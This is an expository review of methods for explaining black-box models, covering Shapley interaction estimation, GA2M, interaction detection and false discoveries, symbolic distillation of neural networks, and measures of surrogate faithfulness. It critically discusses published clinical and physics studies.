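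Exact Shapley calculations become impractical as the number of inputs grows because they need a prediction for every subset of inputs, which is about a million for 20 inputs and 10¹⁵ for 50. *TT-FSI* (2026) reduces the computation with a tensor train, a chain of small arrays that represents one enormous table. It computes "faithful" Shapley interactions, which are the coefficients of the closest surrogate with interactions up to a chosen size.

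The other option is to estimate interactions from a sample of the model's predictions. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits a regression to 10,000 sampled predictions. Including about 1,000 interactions reduced the error in ordinary Shapley values at least sixfold, and 62-fold in one case, compared with including none. Including too many caused overfitting and increased the error again. Interactions are therefore worth modelling even if the goal is only to measure the contributions of single inputs.

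### From suggested pairs to a regression

The software in Levy and O'Malley's *Don't dismiss logistic regression* (2020) trains a random forest, ranks pairs of inputs by their Shapley interaction values, and adds the products of the top pairs to a logistic regression. Across 556 benchmark datasets, forests predicted significantly better than logistic regressions without interactions. This suggests that plain regressions often miss something, but it may not always be an interaction, because forests also fit curved effects of single inputs. Levy and O'Malley applied their procedure to two biomedical datasets, one with mostly linear effects and one with many pairwise interactions, and reported a significant improvement in prediction.

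*Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022) describes a procedure that adds interaction terms to a regression one at a time. A neural network starts from the regression's predictions, so it only has to learn what the regression misses. The analyst ranks pairs of variables by the network's weights, fits a small regression for each of the top five, and keeps the pair with the lowest AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra terms. The next round starts from the updated regression. In one example, adding the first pair reduced the regression's deviance, a measure of its lack of fit, from 596,992 to 561,969. The analyst still has to choose the form of each term, and in a later round x₅²x₆ fitted better than the plain product x₅x₆.

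Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards interpretable machine learning for clinical decision support*, represent interactions with surfaces taken from the black box instead of products of inputs. They take a reference patient with the median value of every input and convert the model's predictions to log-odds. For each input, they plot a curve of how the log-odds change from the reference value as that input varies. They then vary two inputs together to get a surface, and subtract the two inputs' curves and the reference value. Each point on the resulting surface is a double difference with the reference patient at one corner. A logistic LASSO, fitted to patients' outcomes, selects and weights the curves and surfaces. If the black box is a neural network, they can rebuild it with only the selected parts, train it further, and repeat the extraction.

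The result lies between distillation and ordinary regression, because the shapes come from the black box and the weights come from patient data. Walters and colleagues tested it by predicting in-hospital deaths among 7,532 intensive care admissions from the MIMIC-III database. The 14 inputs were mostly averages and standard deviations of measurements from the first 48 hours. The test set had 1,507 admissions.

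| Model | Terms | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14 | 0.797 |
| Neural network | – | 0.815 |
| Parts of the neural network, after further training | 12 | 0.812 |
| Boosted trees | – | 0.791 |
| Parts of the boosted trees | 15 | 0.783 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 24 | 0.793 |

The 95% intervals extend about 0.04 either side, so these data are too imprecise to rank the models with any confidence. The extracted model seems to lose little of the network's accuracy, but plain logistic regression is also close. With outcome-based weights, an extracted model can even outperform a black box that fits poorly. An overfitted support vector machine scored 0.732, while the terms extracted from it scored 0.794.

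The list of selected interactions can depend heavily on which black box the analyst trains, even when the predictions are about equally good. The neural network yielded four interactions, all involving the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. The boosted trees yielded three, none of which matched the network's. When Walters and colleagues left out the standard deviations, these two models again had no interactions in common. The explainable boosting machine selected ten pairs in each version, including all of the network's.

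A follow-up paper, *How to Open a Black Box Classifier for Tabular Data* (Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues, 2023), tested the method on synthetic data with nine inputs, where the right answer was known. In one test, the chance of the outcome was x₃ + x₄ − 2x₃x₄, which is high when exactly one of the two inputs is high. This is a pure interaction, and the method correctly extracted a single pairwise term from a neural network, but it extracted up to 14 terms from a support vector machine.

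In another test, the probability of the outcome was x₇x₈x₉. A model that added three separate curves, one for each variable, with no interaction terms, reached an AUROC of 0.830, when the best possible was 0.836. It came this close mostly because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and log-odds are close to the logarithm of the risk when risks are low, so a sum of curves on the log-odds scale can approximate the product. AUROC is therefore a poor guide to whether an equation lacks an interaction.

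The 2023 paper also reports runs on a diabetes dataset in which the network started from different random weights. Five single effects appeared in every run, but an interaction between glucose and family history appeared in only three. Walters and colleagues call the set of models remarkably stable, which is fair for the single effects.

### A recommender for falls in older people

The largest clinical test is by Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*. They used records of 245,614 people over 50 in south-east Scotland to predict the time to a first fall or related injury. They started with a Cox model, the standard regression for the time until an event, which adds effects to the logarithm of the event rate. It had 58 predictors from the literature and no nonlinear terms or interactions.

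They then trained a random survival forest on 80% of the patients and used its Shapley values to recommend changes:

- drop a predictor if its Shapley values are negligible
- add a curve if a predictor's Shapley values barely correlate with its own values
- split the patients by one predictor, such as age above or below 65, and add an interaction with any other predictor whose Shapley values differ significantly between the groups

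These rules dropped 22 predictors (the abstract gives 23), recommended curves for age and alcohol status, and added 221 interactions. For example, atrial fibrillation lowered the forest's predicted risk in people under 65 and raised it in older people. The results on the remaining 20% of patients follow.

| Model | C-index |
|---|---|
| Original Cox model | 0.805 |
| With curves only | 0.805 |
| With interactions only | 0.811 |
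| With all recommendations | 0.815 |
| Random survival forest | 0.820 |

The improvement of 0.010 has a 95% interval of 0.008 to 0.013, so chance does not explain it, and it closes two thirds of the gap to the forest. Calibration less clearly improved. The calibration slope, ideally 1, moved from 1.063 to 0.950, and a slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, a typical sign of overfitting.

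The rule for interactions also looks far too lenient. Yan and colleagues split the patients by ten predictors. If the second predictor in each pair came from the 36 they kept, only 305 pairs were possible, and the rule accepted 221 of them. This is probably because Shapley values can differ between groups without any interaction. If strokes are more common in older people, the Shapley values for stroke will be distributed differently in older and younger patients even when a stroke has the same effect in both groups. With thousands of patients, a significance test will detect even slight differences like these.

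The scale of the forest's output may add to the problem. Random survival forests normally return a score that is not logarithmic, so effects that add up in a Cox model can appear as interactions in the forest. Yan and colleagues also checked all 221 recommended interactions against the medical literature and found support for every one, but a check that rejects none of them is weak evidence that they are real.

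They repeated the procedure on two small public datasets, but the results are weak evidence. For 686 breast cancer patients, the C-index rose from 0.665 to 0.687. For 1,151 patients with HIV, it rose from 0.725 to 0.770, but the calibration slope worsened from 1.156 to 1.650, which the paper describes as similar. The HIV test set would have contained only about 24 events, yet the published confidence interval is 0.770 to 0.770.

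The final equation for falls has about 260 coefficients. Readers can compute a risk from it, but most would struggle to see how age affects that risk because age appears in many of the products. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with a penalised regression such as LASSO, which could have searched the same products without a forest. That comparison would show whether the black box contributes anything.

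### Additive models that learn pairs directly

A generalized additive model replaces each coefficient of a regression with a curve. GA2M adds a few pairwise surfaces:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where g is the log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. The program first fits the best model without pairs. It then ranks every pair by how well it explains the remaining error and adds the top k, with cross-validation to choose k. Explainable boosting machines are a popular implementation that builds the curves and surfaces from small trees. Plots of these functions describe the model exactly, so there is no surrogate and no question of faithfulness. The drawback is that the model is a set of plots or lookup tables instead of a short equation.

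Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used GA2M to predict deaths among 14,199 pneumonia patients and to predict hospital readmissions within 30 days. The table lists each model's AUROC.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves and pairs (GA2M) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
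| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Curves account for about three quarters of the improvement over logistic regression for pneumonia and nearly nine tenths for readmissions. The pneumonia model kept only ten of 1,035 possible pairwise interactions, including age with cancer. An analyst who wants to improve a plain regression should therefore probably try curves before interactions.

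The best-known finding from this model is a single-input term that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home. Developers can see the asthma term in a GA2M and delete or correct it, whereas they might never notice the problem in a black box.

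Pairwise interactions also add little in survival data. *Extending the Neural Additive Model for Survival Analysis with EHR Data* (Peroni, Kurban and colleagues, 2022) used small neural networks for the curves and allowed at most five pairs. Adding pairs raised the C-index on all five datasets, but by only 0.003 to 0.019. On the dataset with the fewest events, 248 stomach cancers among nearly 60,000 people, a linear Cox model scored 0.763 and the additive model with pairs scored 0.743.

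On a heart attack dataset, boosted trees scored 0.870 and an additive model whose only interactions were pairwise scored 0.756. The gap may come from duplicate records in the dataset rather than from complex interactions. Peroni and colleagues suspect that the trees memorised patients who appeared in both the training and test sets. It makes sense to check that a black box's advantage is real before searching for the terms that explain it.

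These models still quantify uncertainty poorly. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) derives confidence intervals for the curves by averaging the trees instead of adding them up, which avoids refitting the model to many resampled datasets. The theory assumes that the true relationship is a sum of single-variable effects, so it provides no intervals for pairwise terms.

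### False interactions

Suppose ten predictors have no interactions and an analyst tests all 45 pairwise products at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 90%, and the smallest p-value will typically be about 0.015. The same problem arises if the analyst tests only one pair but chooses it with a black box trained on the same patients, because that pair was selected as the strongest of 45.

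Correlated inputs can produce false interactions even in a large dataset. When blood pressure closely follows age, the product of the two can approximate age squared. Adding that product to a regression with only straight-line effects will then improve the fit, even if the true effect is a curve in age. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain strong interactions that are absent from the true relationship. For tree ensembles, they suggest favouring repeated splits on the same input over splits on a new one. In a regression, the analyst can first add curved terms for both inputs and then check whether the product still improves the fit.

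If a black box overfits, the terms extracted from it can overfit too. In the MIMIC-III study, a version with nine inputs used 43 terms extracted from a random forest. Its AUROC was 0.923 on the training patients but 0.778 on the test patients, slightly below logistic regression at 0.785. The forest had partly memorised the training outcomes, so terms built from its predictions seemed far more useful on those patients than they were.

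Friedman and Popescu's remedy is to estimate how large H becomes when there are no interactions. The analyst fits a model without interactions, uses it to generate artificial outcomes for the same patients, retrains the black box on those outcomes, and recomputes H. After many repetitions, the original H should be clearly larger than the artificial values if the interaction is real. This requires the training data and a lot of computing time, so query access is not enough.

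Chen and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false interactions among those reported. Their method, Diamond, trains the model on the real inputs together with "knockoffs", artificial inputs that have the same correlations but no additional information about the outcome. Pairs that include a knockoff show how high a false interaction can score. Existing scores tend to favour pairs of inputs that are each important on their own, so Diamond first removes those individual effects. Without this step, the method failed to control the false discovery rate.

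The Diamond paper tested the method on ten known functions, each with 30 inputs, ten of which affected the output, and set a target false discovery rate of 20%. Diamond stayed within this target, while three simpler methods, two of them based on permutation p-values, did not. The simulated inputs were independent, so the test leaves out the correlations that cause so much trouble in clinical data. A 20% rate means about one in five reported interactions may be false.

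Splitting the data is simpler. *iLOCO* (2025) makes few assumptions about the data. It trains models on one part and uses the other to compute a confidence interval for how much an interaction contributes to predictive accuracy. For a regression, the analyst can choose the product terms using one group of patients and test them on another, though this can't show whether the interactions also hold at other hospitals.

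Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each step, and interactions need large samples. In the example model, with evenly spread inputs, an analyst would need about 3,700 patients, by a standard approximation, for an 80% chance of detecting the coefficient of 1.5 at the 5% level. Testing all 45 pairs of ten predictors, with a correction for multiple testing, would raise the figure to about 8,000. If a black box reliably narrowed the list to one pair, the test would again need only about 3,700 patients, but training the black box would require a separate set of patients.

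## Replacing parts of a neural network with equations

An analyst who has the whole network, and not only query access, can fit a formula to one part of it instead of to its predictions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on sample data and record the inputs and outputs of the chosen part.
2. Search for a formula that reproduces the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs.
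3. Put the formula in place of the part.
4. Retrain the rest of the network, or refit the formula's constants to the original data, to reduce the errors that the replacement introduced.

The last step, refitting the constants to the data, usually improves predictions. But it also changes what the formula describes, because only the formula's form still comes from the network.

### Why smaller searches are easier

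Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, use an example to show why fitting equations to a network's parts separately makes the search easier. An outcome z depends on 100 time points with five measurements each, through z = f(Σ g(xⱼ)). If there are a billion candidate formulas for f and a billion for g, a direct search faces 10¹⁸ combinations. If a network has already learned f and g as separate parts, each can be fitted on its own, and the search covers only two billion formulas. In general, with N candidates for each part, the total falls from N² to 2N. Each search also has fewer inputs, five for g and one for f, instead of 500.

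This works only if the network's parts correspond to f and g. In a plain composition f(g(x)), the inner part could compute g³ and the outer part could take the cube root before applying f. The predictions would be identical, but both formulas would be harder to find. The sum in the example removes most of this ambiguity, because the outer part receives only the total and cannot recover a sum of numbers from the sum of their cubes. It can still undo a change of scale or a constant shift, so the recovered g may differ from the true one by a scale factor, a constant, or both.

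### Forces between particles

Physical forces have this structure, because the forces on a particle add up. Cranmer and colleagues therefore used graph networks, which compute a particle's acceleration in two stages:

acceleration of particle i = U(i, Σⱼ M(i, j))

M is a small neural network that takes the properties of two particles and returns a "message", a list of numbers. The graph network adds up the messages that each particle receives, and a second small network, U, turns the total into an acceleration. If M computes forces, U only has to divide the total by the particle's mass.

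However, M does not have to compute forces. Cranmer and colleagues give a rough proof that it must do so, up to a linear transformation, if the network predicts perfectly and each message contains as many numbers as there are spatial dimensions. They tested four designs on simulations of four or eight particles, with four force laws in two and three dimensions. The last two columns of the table are for springs in two dimensions.

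| Message design | Force laws recovered, out of 8 | R² between messages and true forces | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, no restriction | 0 | 0.03 | 0.047 |
| 2 or 3 numbers, matching the dimensions | 8 | 1.00 | 0.046 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size | 6 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
| 100 random numbers, kept close to a standard normal distribution | 4 | 0.88 | 1.7 |

The first three networks predict the springs about equally well, but the search found no force law in the first. An analyst therefore cannot judge from predictive accuracy alone whether a network contains a part worth distilling.

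For gravity in three dimensions, one recovered message was m₂(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy)/r³, where m₂ is the other particle's mass, Δx and Δy are displacements and r is the distance. Since Δx/r and Δy/r only give direction, the strength falls with 1/r², as expected for gravity. The receiving particle's mass is missing from the formula. Tan and colleagues found the same in their replication and explain that M can compute accelerations instead of forces, in which case that mass cancels out.

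Cranmer and colleagues also ran a search directly on the simulation data for six particles, and it returned a meaningless formula that fitted poorly. This supports the argument about search size, but the comparison is uneven because the search on the messages was given displacements and distances as inputs, while the direct search apparently had to work from raw positions.

SymTorch, the software by Tan and colleagues, automates these steps for networks written in PyTorch, a standard programming library. It runs PySR on the recorded values and keeps the formula differentiable, so gradient descent can still train the parts around it. In their version of the particle experiment, they gradually switched off the message numbers that varied least. The search then found the correct form for both messages under all four force laws, although one formula for electric charges left out Δy. The pruning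 stopped at the true number of dimensions, and the paper gives no rule for finding that number, even though it presents pruning as a way to avoid needing to know it in advance. Their unrestricted network did better than its 2020 counterpart, with the correct form in four of eight messages.

### A formula for dark matter

The particle experiments had known answers. Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem without one, using a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is, from the masses, positions and velocities of the halo and its neighbours. With a penalty on message size, only one of the 100 message numbers varied noticeably, so the search had just one message formula to find. Combined with the formula for U, it gave

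density excess of halo i = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

Here M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and C₁ to C₇ are constants refitted to the data. The equation's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula the researchers designed by hand.

Both formulas effectively apply a distance cutoff, although they look different. The hand-designed one adds up the mass of all neighbours within 20 distance units, a radius the researchers chose. In the discovered one, the fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour's weight stays nearly constant up to a certain distance, which was also fitted, and then drops almost to zero. Fitting the radius in the hand-designed formula as well would show how much of the improvement comes from the new form.

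In a second test, Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest 20% of halos before training. They obtained a formula of the same form and refitted its constants to the remaining halos.

| | Error on halos used for training | Error on the dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar halos but much more accurate on the unfamiliar, dense ones. It therefore cannot closely match the network on the dense halos, where these errors imply that the two models' predictions differ by at least 0.053 on average.

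### Physics from few or indirect measurements

Tan and colleagues next distilled physics-informed neural networks. Training penalises predictions that violate a known differential equation, so these networks can learn from very little data. For each of three systems, they trained a network on ten data points, queried it at 5,000 points and ran PySR on the results.

| System | True solution | Recovered formula |
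|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Travelling wave | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.10) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.63t) |

The recovered forms are correct except for a small phase shift in the oscillator's, but the researchers supplied the governing equation in each case. For the heat and wave equations, they also supplied the starting and boundary conditions, which left only one physical constant to learn from the data. The experiment shows that distillation can turn a known law into an explicit solution, which is easier than discovering a law. The ten data points had no noise, so a direct search might also have found formulas this short. The paper does not report that comparison.

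The third physics experiment used the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic. Tan and colleagues simulated one long trajectory and mixed its three variables into ten artificial measurements. Their network used a linear layer to compress the ten measurements to three numbers, predicted how fast these would change, and converted these three rates back to ten. They distilled the part that predicted the rates into three formulas, then retrained the linear layers around them.

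On the second half of the same trajectory, the mean squared error was 8.2 for the network, 15.7 for the version with formulas, and 12.7 for that version after retraining, all under 0.2% of the variance of 8,631. On 200 new trajectories from random starting points, both versions with formulas had much lower errors than the original network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to its one trajectory.

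The choice of operators probably also helped. PySR could use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so every candidate was a polynomial. The Lorenz equations are polynomials of degree two, and they remain so in any linear coordinates. The network's function is made of flat pieces, which fit poorly once a trajectory leaves the region the network was trained on. The recovered formulas predicted new trajectories better than the network, even though two of the three contain third-degree terms and so cannot be the true equations.

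### Arithmetic in a language model

SymTorch can also fit formulas to a whole model instead of one of its parts. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to add and multiply three-digit numbers, count the ones in six-digit strings of zeros and ones, and convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. They then fitted formulas to its numerical answers.

The correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but PySR's selection rule selected a longer one each time. For multiplication, it chose x₀x₁ + x₁/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀). Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as systematic errors in what the model has learned.

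That interpretation needs more support. For whole numbers in the hundreds, the sine varies erratically from one number to the next, and the fraction becomes large only where the sine is close to 0.05. Such a term can match a few scattered mistakes without describing any rule behind them. Testing the formula's predicted errors on new multiplication problems would show whether it describes a rule or only matches those mistakes, but the paper reports no such test. The formula printed for temperature must contain a mistake, because it converts 30 °C to about 32 °F instead of 86 °F.

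### Replacing transformer layers

In the last SymTorch experiment, Tan and colleagues tried to speed up Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers, by replacing multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with equations. Each layer of a transformer like this one contains an MLP, an ordinary neural network that accounts for much of the computation. This model's MLPs take in and return 1,536 numbers, far too many for symbolic regression. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to compress the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to eight. PySR then fitted one formula to each compressed output.

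They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The original model's perplexity was 10.79, and the middle columns of the table show how much it rose under three conditions. In the compression-only condition, the original MLPs still ran, but their inputs and outputs were compressed.

| MLPs replaced | Formulas | Compression only | MLPs skipped | Extra throughput with formulas |
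|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |

Compression alone degrades the model at least as much as compression with formulas, so most of the loss comes from reducing the dimensions. Replacing a single MLP with formulas avoids only about a fifth of the loss from skipping that MLP. The researchers chose the layers that were easiest to replace. In the model's second layer, compression raised perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raised it by 1,982.

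Tan and colleagues' measurements support a competitive trade-off between speed and perplexity for the versions with one to four replaced MLPs, though the paper claims it for up to seven. With five replaced, the model has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (14.21) but processes 5,302 tokens per second, compared with 6,048 for Llama. With six or seven replaced, it is slower than Llama and has higher perplexity. Perplexities are also hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently.

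A plain linear map would have been a useful baseline. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced single MLPs with linear maps in six other language models. In GPT-2 Large, no single replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was under 4% for most middle layers but 513% for the first layer. Replacing one layer of Qwen with formulas raised perplexity by about 4%. These figures come from different models and are not directly comparable, but they leave open whether searching for nonlinear formulas improved on a linear map. Balogh also replaced four MLPs in GPT-2 Medium and retrained the model, which lowered its perplexity by 10.2%. Retraining the unmodified model lowered it by 14.8%, so retraining can hide the harm done by a replacement.

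None of this makes the language model easier to understand. The formula is short, but its variables are 32 principal components with no obvious meaning.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Cranmer and colleagues built the additive structure of forces into their networks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested a transformer without that structure in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where planets would move next, and its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on examples of gravitational force and ran PySR on its force predictions, with the two masses and the distance between them as inputs.

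In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². Five searches on different samples gave five different formulas, including sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and cos(cos(e^m₂)). As a control, Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on the predictions of a simple model, which received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar examples. This search recovered Newton's law all five times.

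The control rules out the search settings as the cause of the failure. The control's task was easier, though, because a planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the transformer could not infer the mass from positions. To compensate, the researchers included two known forces from every test orbit in the additional training. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, where both bodies move. The search then returned m₁e^(−r), which is also wrong.

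These results are good evidence that the transformer learned to predict orbits without learning something it could readily reuse to predict forces. They are weaker evidence for the paper's description of a model that behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. All five searches used the same trained model and differed only in the choice of 1,000 test points. If no short formula fits a model's predictions, a search will return whichever formula happens to match the sample best, and a new sample will produce a new formula. Some of the formulas hardly describe any pattern. A planet's mass in the simulation is at most 0.001, so if PySR received the masses in the same units, either cos(cos(2.19m₁)) or cos(cos(e^m₂)) is practically a constant, depending on which symbol stands for the planet. The paper does not report how closely the formulas fit the transformer's predictions, which would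 show whether any of them were worth interpreting.

Anyone distilling a model can repeat the search on new samples and, as this experiment did, also run it on a control model known to follow the expected law.

### How architecture decides what there is to find

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the transformer's failure to its input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear readout of the learned tokens recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, which makes it hard to compute distances and even harder to compute forces.

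Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on a simpler set of orbits, with continuous coordinates and noise added to the inputs. They varied how many past positions the model could use. Under Newton's laws, the current and previous positions are enough to determine the next one, while fitting an ellipse works better with many points. The table shows how well a linear readout of the model's internal values recovered each kind of quantity.

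| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately. Its internal values match Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, which is as compact as Newton's but uses different quantities. An analyst who searched this model for a force law might find nothing and wrongly conclude that it had no simple structure. Liu and colleagues did not recover formulas, and their linear readouts worked only because they knew which quantities to look for.

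A compact formula can therefore be missing because the network spreads one function over many parts, as in the graph network with unrestricted messages, or because it has learned a different description from the one the analyst expects. Building the right structure into the network helps with both problems. Vafa and colleagues note that Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation in 2023 from a graph network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

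Such guidance is seldom available for clinical networks, because there is no known law for how age and blood pressure should combine. An ordinary network mixes all its inputs in the first layer, so no part of it corresponds to a single medical effect. The additive networks in the previous section are better candidates, since each part handles one input or one pair. For the example model, an analyst could distil the age curve, the blood pressure curve and the joint surface separately. However, part of the age effect can shift from the age curve into the joint surface without changing any prediction, so the analyst would first need a rule for dividing effects between the curves and the surface, such as the functional ANOVA decomposition.

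## Measuring faithfulness and the cost of brevity

A surrogate can reproduce nearly all the variation in a model's output and still be wrong about the patients at highest risk. For the example model, −3 + 2a + b + 1.5ab, the best additive formula is −3.375 + 2.75a + 1.75b, which has an R² of 0.983 against the model's log-odds. When a and b are both 1, the formula's log-odds are 0.375 too low, so it predicts a risk of 75% instead of 82%.

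### What each measure misses

The table scores the additive formula in several ways, with a and b spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| R² on log-odds | 0.983 | Large errors in small groups |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.094 in log-odds, 1.5 percentage points in risk | Where the errors are |
| Rank correlation | About 0.99 | Errors that leave the order unchanged |
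| Agreement on whether the risk exceeds 30% | 97% | The size of the errors, and errors away from 30% |
| Largest difference | 0.375 in log-odds, 8 percentage points in risk | How many patients it affects |

R² compares the surrogate's errors with the spread of the model's outputs, so a wide spread makes the errors look small. Among patients with a and b both above 0.9, the model's outputs vary little and the surrogate's predictions are about 0.3 too low on average. R² within that group is about −5, so predicting the model's average output for every patient in the group would be much more accurate.

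The mean absolute difference is easier to interpret because it has units, but it matters whether those units are log-odds or risk. An increase of 0.375 in log-odds raises a risk of 40% to 49%, but a risk of 0.1% only to about 0.15%.

Rank correlation, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the predictions. The model and the surrogate rank the four corners of the square in the same order, so their rank correlation there is 1, even though the surrogate is off by 0.375 at every corner.

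Agreement at a threshold is closest to how clinicians use a risk score. Here, about four fifths of the disagreements concern older patients with fairly low blood pressure, whose risk is above 30% according to the surrogate but not the original model. Agreement can also be high simply because the model flags few patients. If it flags 5% of them, a formula that flags nobody agrees with it 95% of the time.

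Each of these figures also depends on the inputs the analyst tests. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (Taylor, Louis and Mocko, 2025) illustrates this with the approximation sin x ≈ x, which is accurate to within 1% for angles up to about 14 degrees and useless for large ones, so it has no single level of faithfulness.

### Looking for the worst case

The largest difference between the equation's predictions and the black-box model's can reveal an error confined to one corner of the input space, but it is harder to measure than the average difference. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes assessing a model by its maximum deviation from a trusted reference model. For decision trees, linear models and additive models, an analyst can compute this maximum exactly from the model's structure. For a general black box, the analyst has to search for it by querying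 the model.

Random queries are unlikely to find the largest difference between the model and the surrogate when there are many inputs. With two inputs, 1,000 random queries have a 92% chance of including a point within 0.05 of the corner (1,1) on both inputs. With ten inputs, the chance of getting that close to a given corner falls to about one in 10¹⁰ for the same 1,000 queries. An optimiser that searches for the largest difference works better, although the true maximum may be larger than the one it finds. The search should also exclude impossible patients, because otherwise it may report a difference that affects no real patient.

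Subgroup averages are less sensitive to a single outlier. Among patients with a and b both above 0.9, the mean absolute difference is 0.30, more than three times the overall figure. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured faithfulness separately for demographic groups in four datasets and found gaps of up to 7%. The overall average therefore overstated how faithful the explanations were for some groups.

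### A linear surrogate for SCORE2

SCORE2 is a European equation for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. It is public, but it nests exponentials and logarithms in a way that few patients could follow. Rojo, Lamqaddam and colleagues (2024), in *Petal-X*, approximated it with a linear formula for each sex, so that a chart could show how much each risk factor contributes. The formula for men is

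risk = 0.087 × age + 0.058 × systolic pressure + 0.037 × smoking + 0.022 × non-HDL cholesterol

Smoking is coded as 0 or 1. The other inputs are scaled from 0 to 1 over the ranges 45 to 70 years, 100 to 180 mmHg and 3 to 7 mmol/L.

The researchers fitted the formulas to SCORE2's predictions for 1,762 people in the Framingham Heart Study. They then compared the formulas with the printed colour charts that doctors already use, which are also simplified versions of SCORE2.

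| | Rank correlation with SCORE2, men | Rank correlation with SCORE2, women |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| Printed chart | 0.947 | 0.949 |

Rojo and colleagues judged the formulas adequate on this basis. The comparison slightly favours the formulas, because it used the same people they were fitted on. A more serious problem is that rank correlation was the only measure of faithfulness, so the results do not show how far the formulas' risks are from the original model's.

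Some errors are visible from the formulas. They have no constant term, so they give zero risk to a 45-year-old non-smoker with the lowest blood pressure and cholesterol, whereas SCORE2 gives 1.3% for men and 0.7% for women. They also cannot exceed 20.4% for men and 12.6% for women. In SCORE2 the risk factors roughly multiply one another's effects, so a sum is probably too low for the highest-risk patients as well, just as the additive surrogate is too low at both (0,0) and (1,1).

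The tool is meant partly to show patients how changing a risk factor would affect their risk. The linear formula predicts that lowering systolic pressure from 180 to 100 reduces every man's risk by 5.8 percentage points, regardless of his age or whether he smokes. In SCORE2, the reduction depends on his other risk factors. A high rank correlation across patients doesn't show that the formula predicts these within-patient changes correctly. In a trial with 88 healthcare students, the tool worked better than the charts for comparing the contributions of risk factors, but it displayed the surrogate's contributions rather than SCORE2's.

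### Faithfulness, accuracy and length

Faithfulness limits how much accuracy a surrogate can lose. If errors are measured as root mean squares, a surrogate's error against real outcomes is at most the model's error plus the difference between surrogate and model. In the concrete-strength experiment by Crabbe and colleagues, the support vector machine's error was about 0.26 and the surrogate differed from it by about 0.05. The surrogate's error therefore could not exceed about 0.32, and it was 0.29.

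A surrogate that is faithful to a bad model also reproduces its errors. The formula for one wine-quality network had an R² of 0.964 against the network and predicted the real ratings just as poorly as the network did.

Accuracy is a much weaker guide to faithfulness. Two models that each have an error of 0.26 can differ by up to 0.52 if they are wrong in opposite directions. Chance variation in outcomes also hides a surrogate's flaws. Detecting the example's interaction requires about 3,700 patients, so in a test set of a few hundred, the additive formula would usually seem as accurate as the model.

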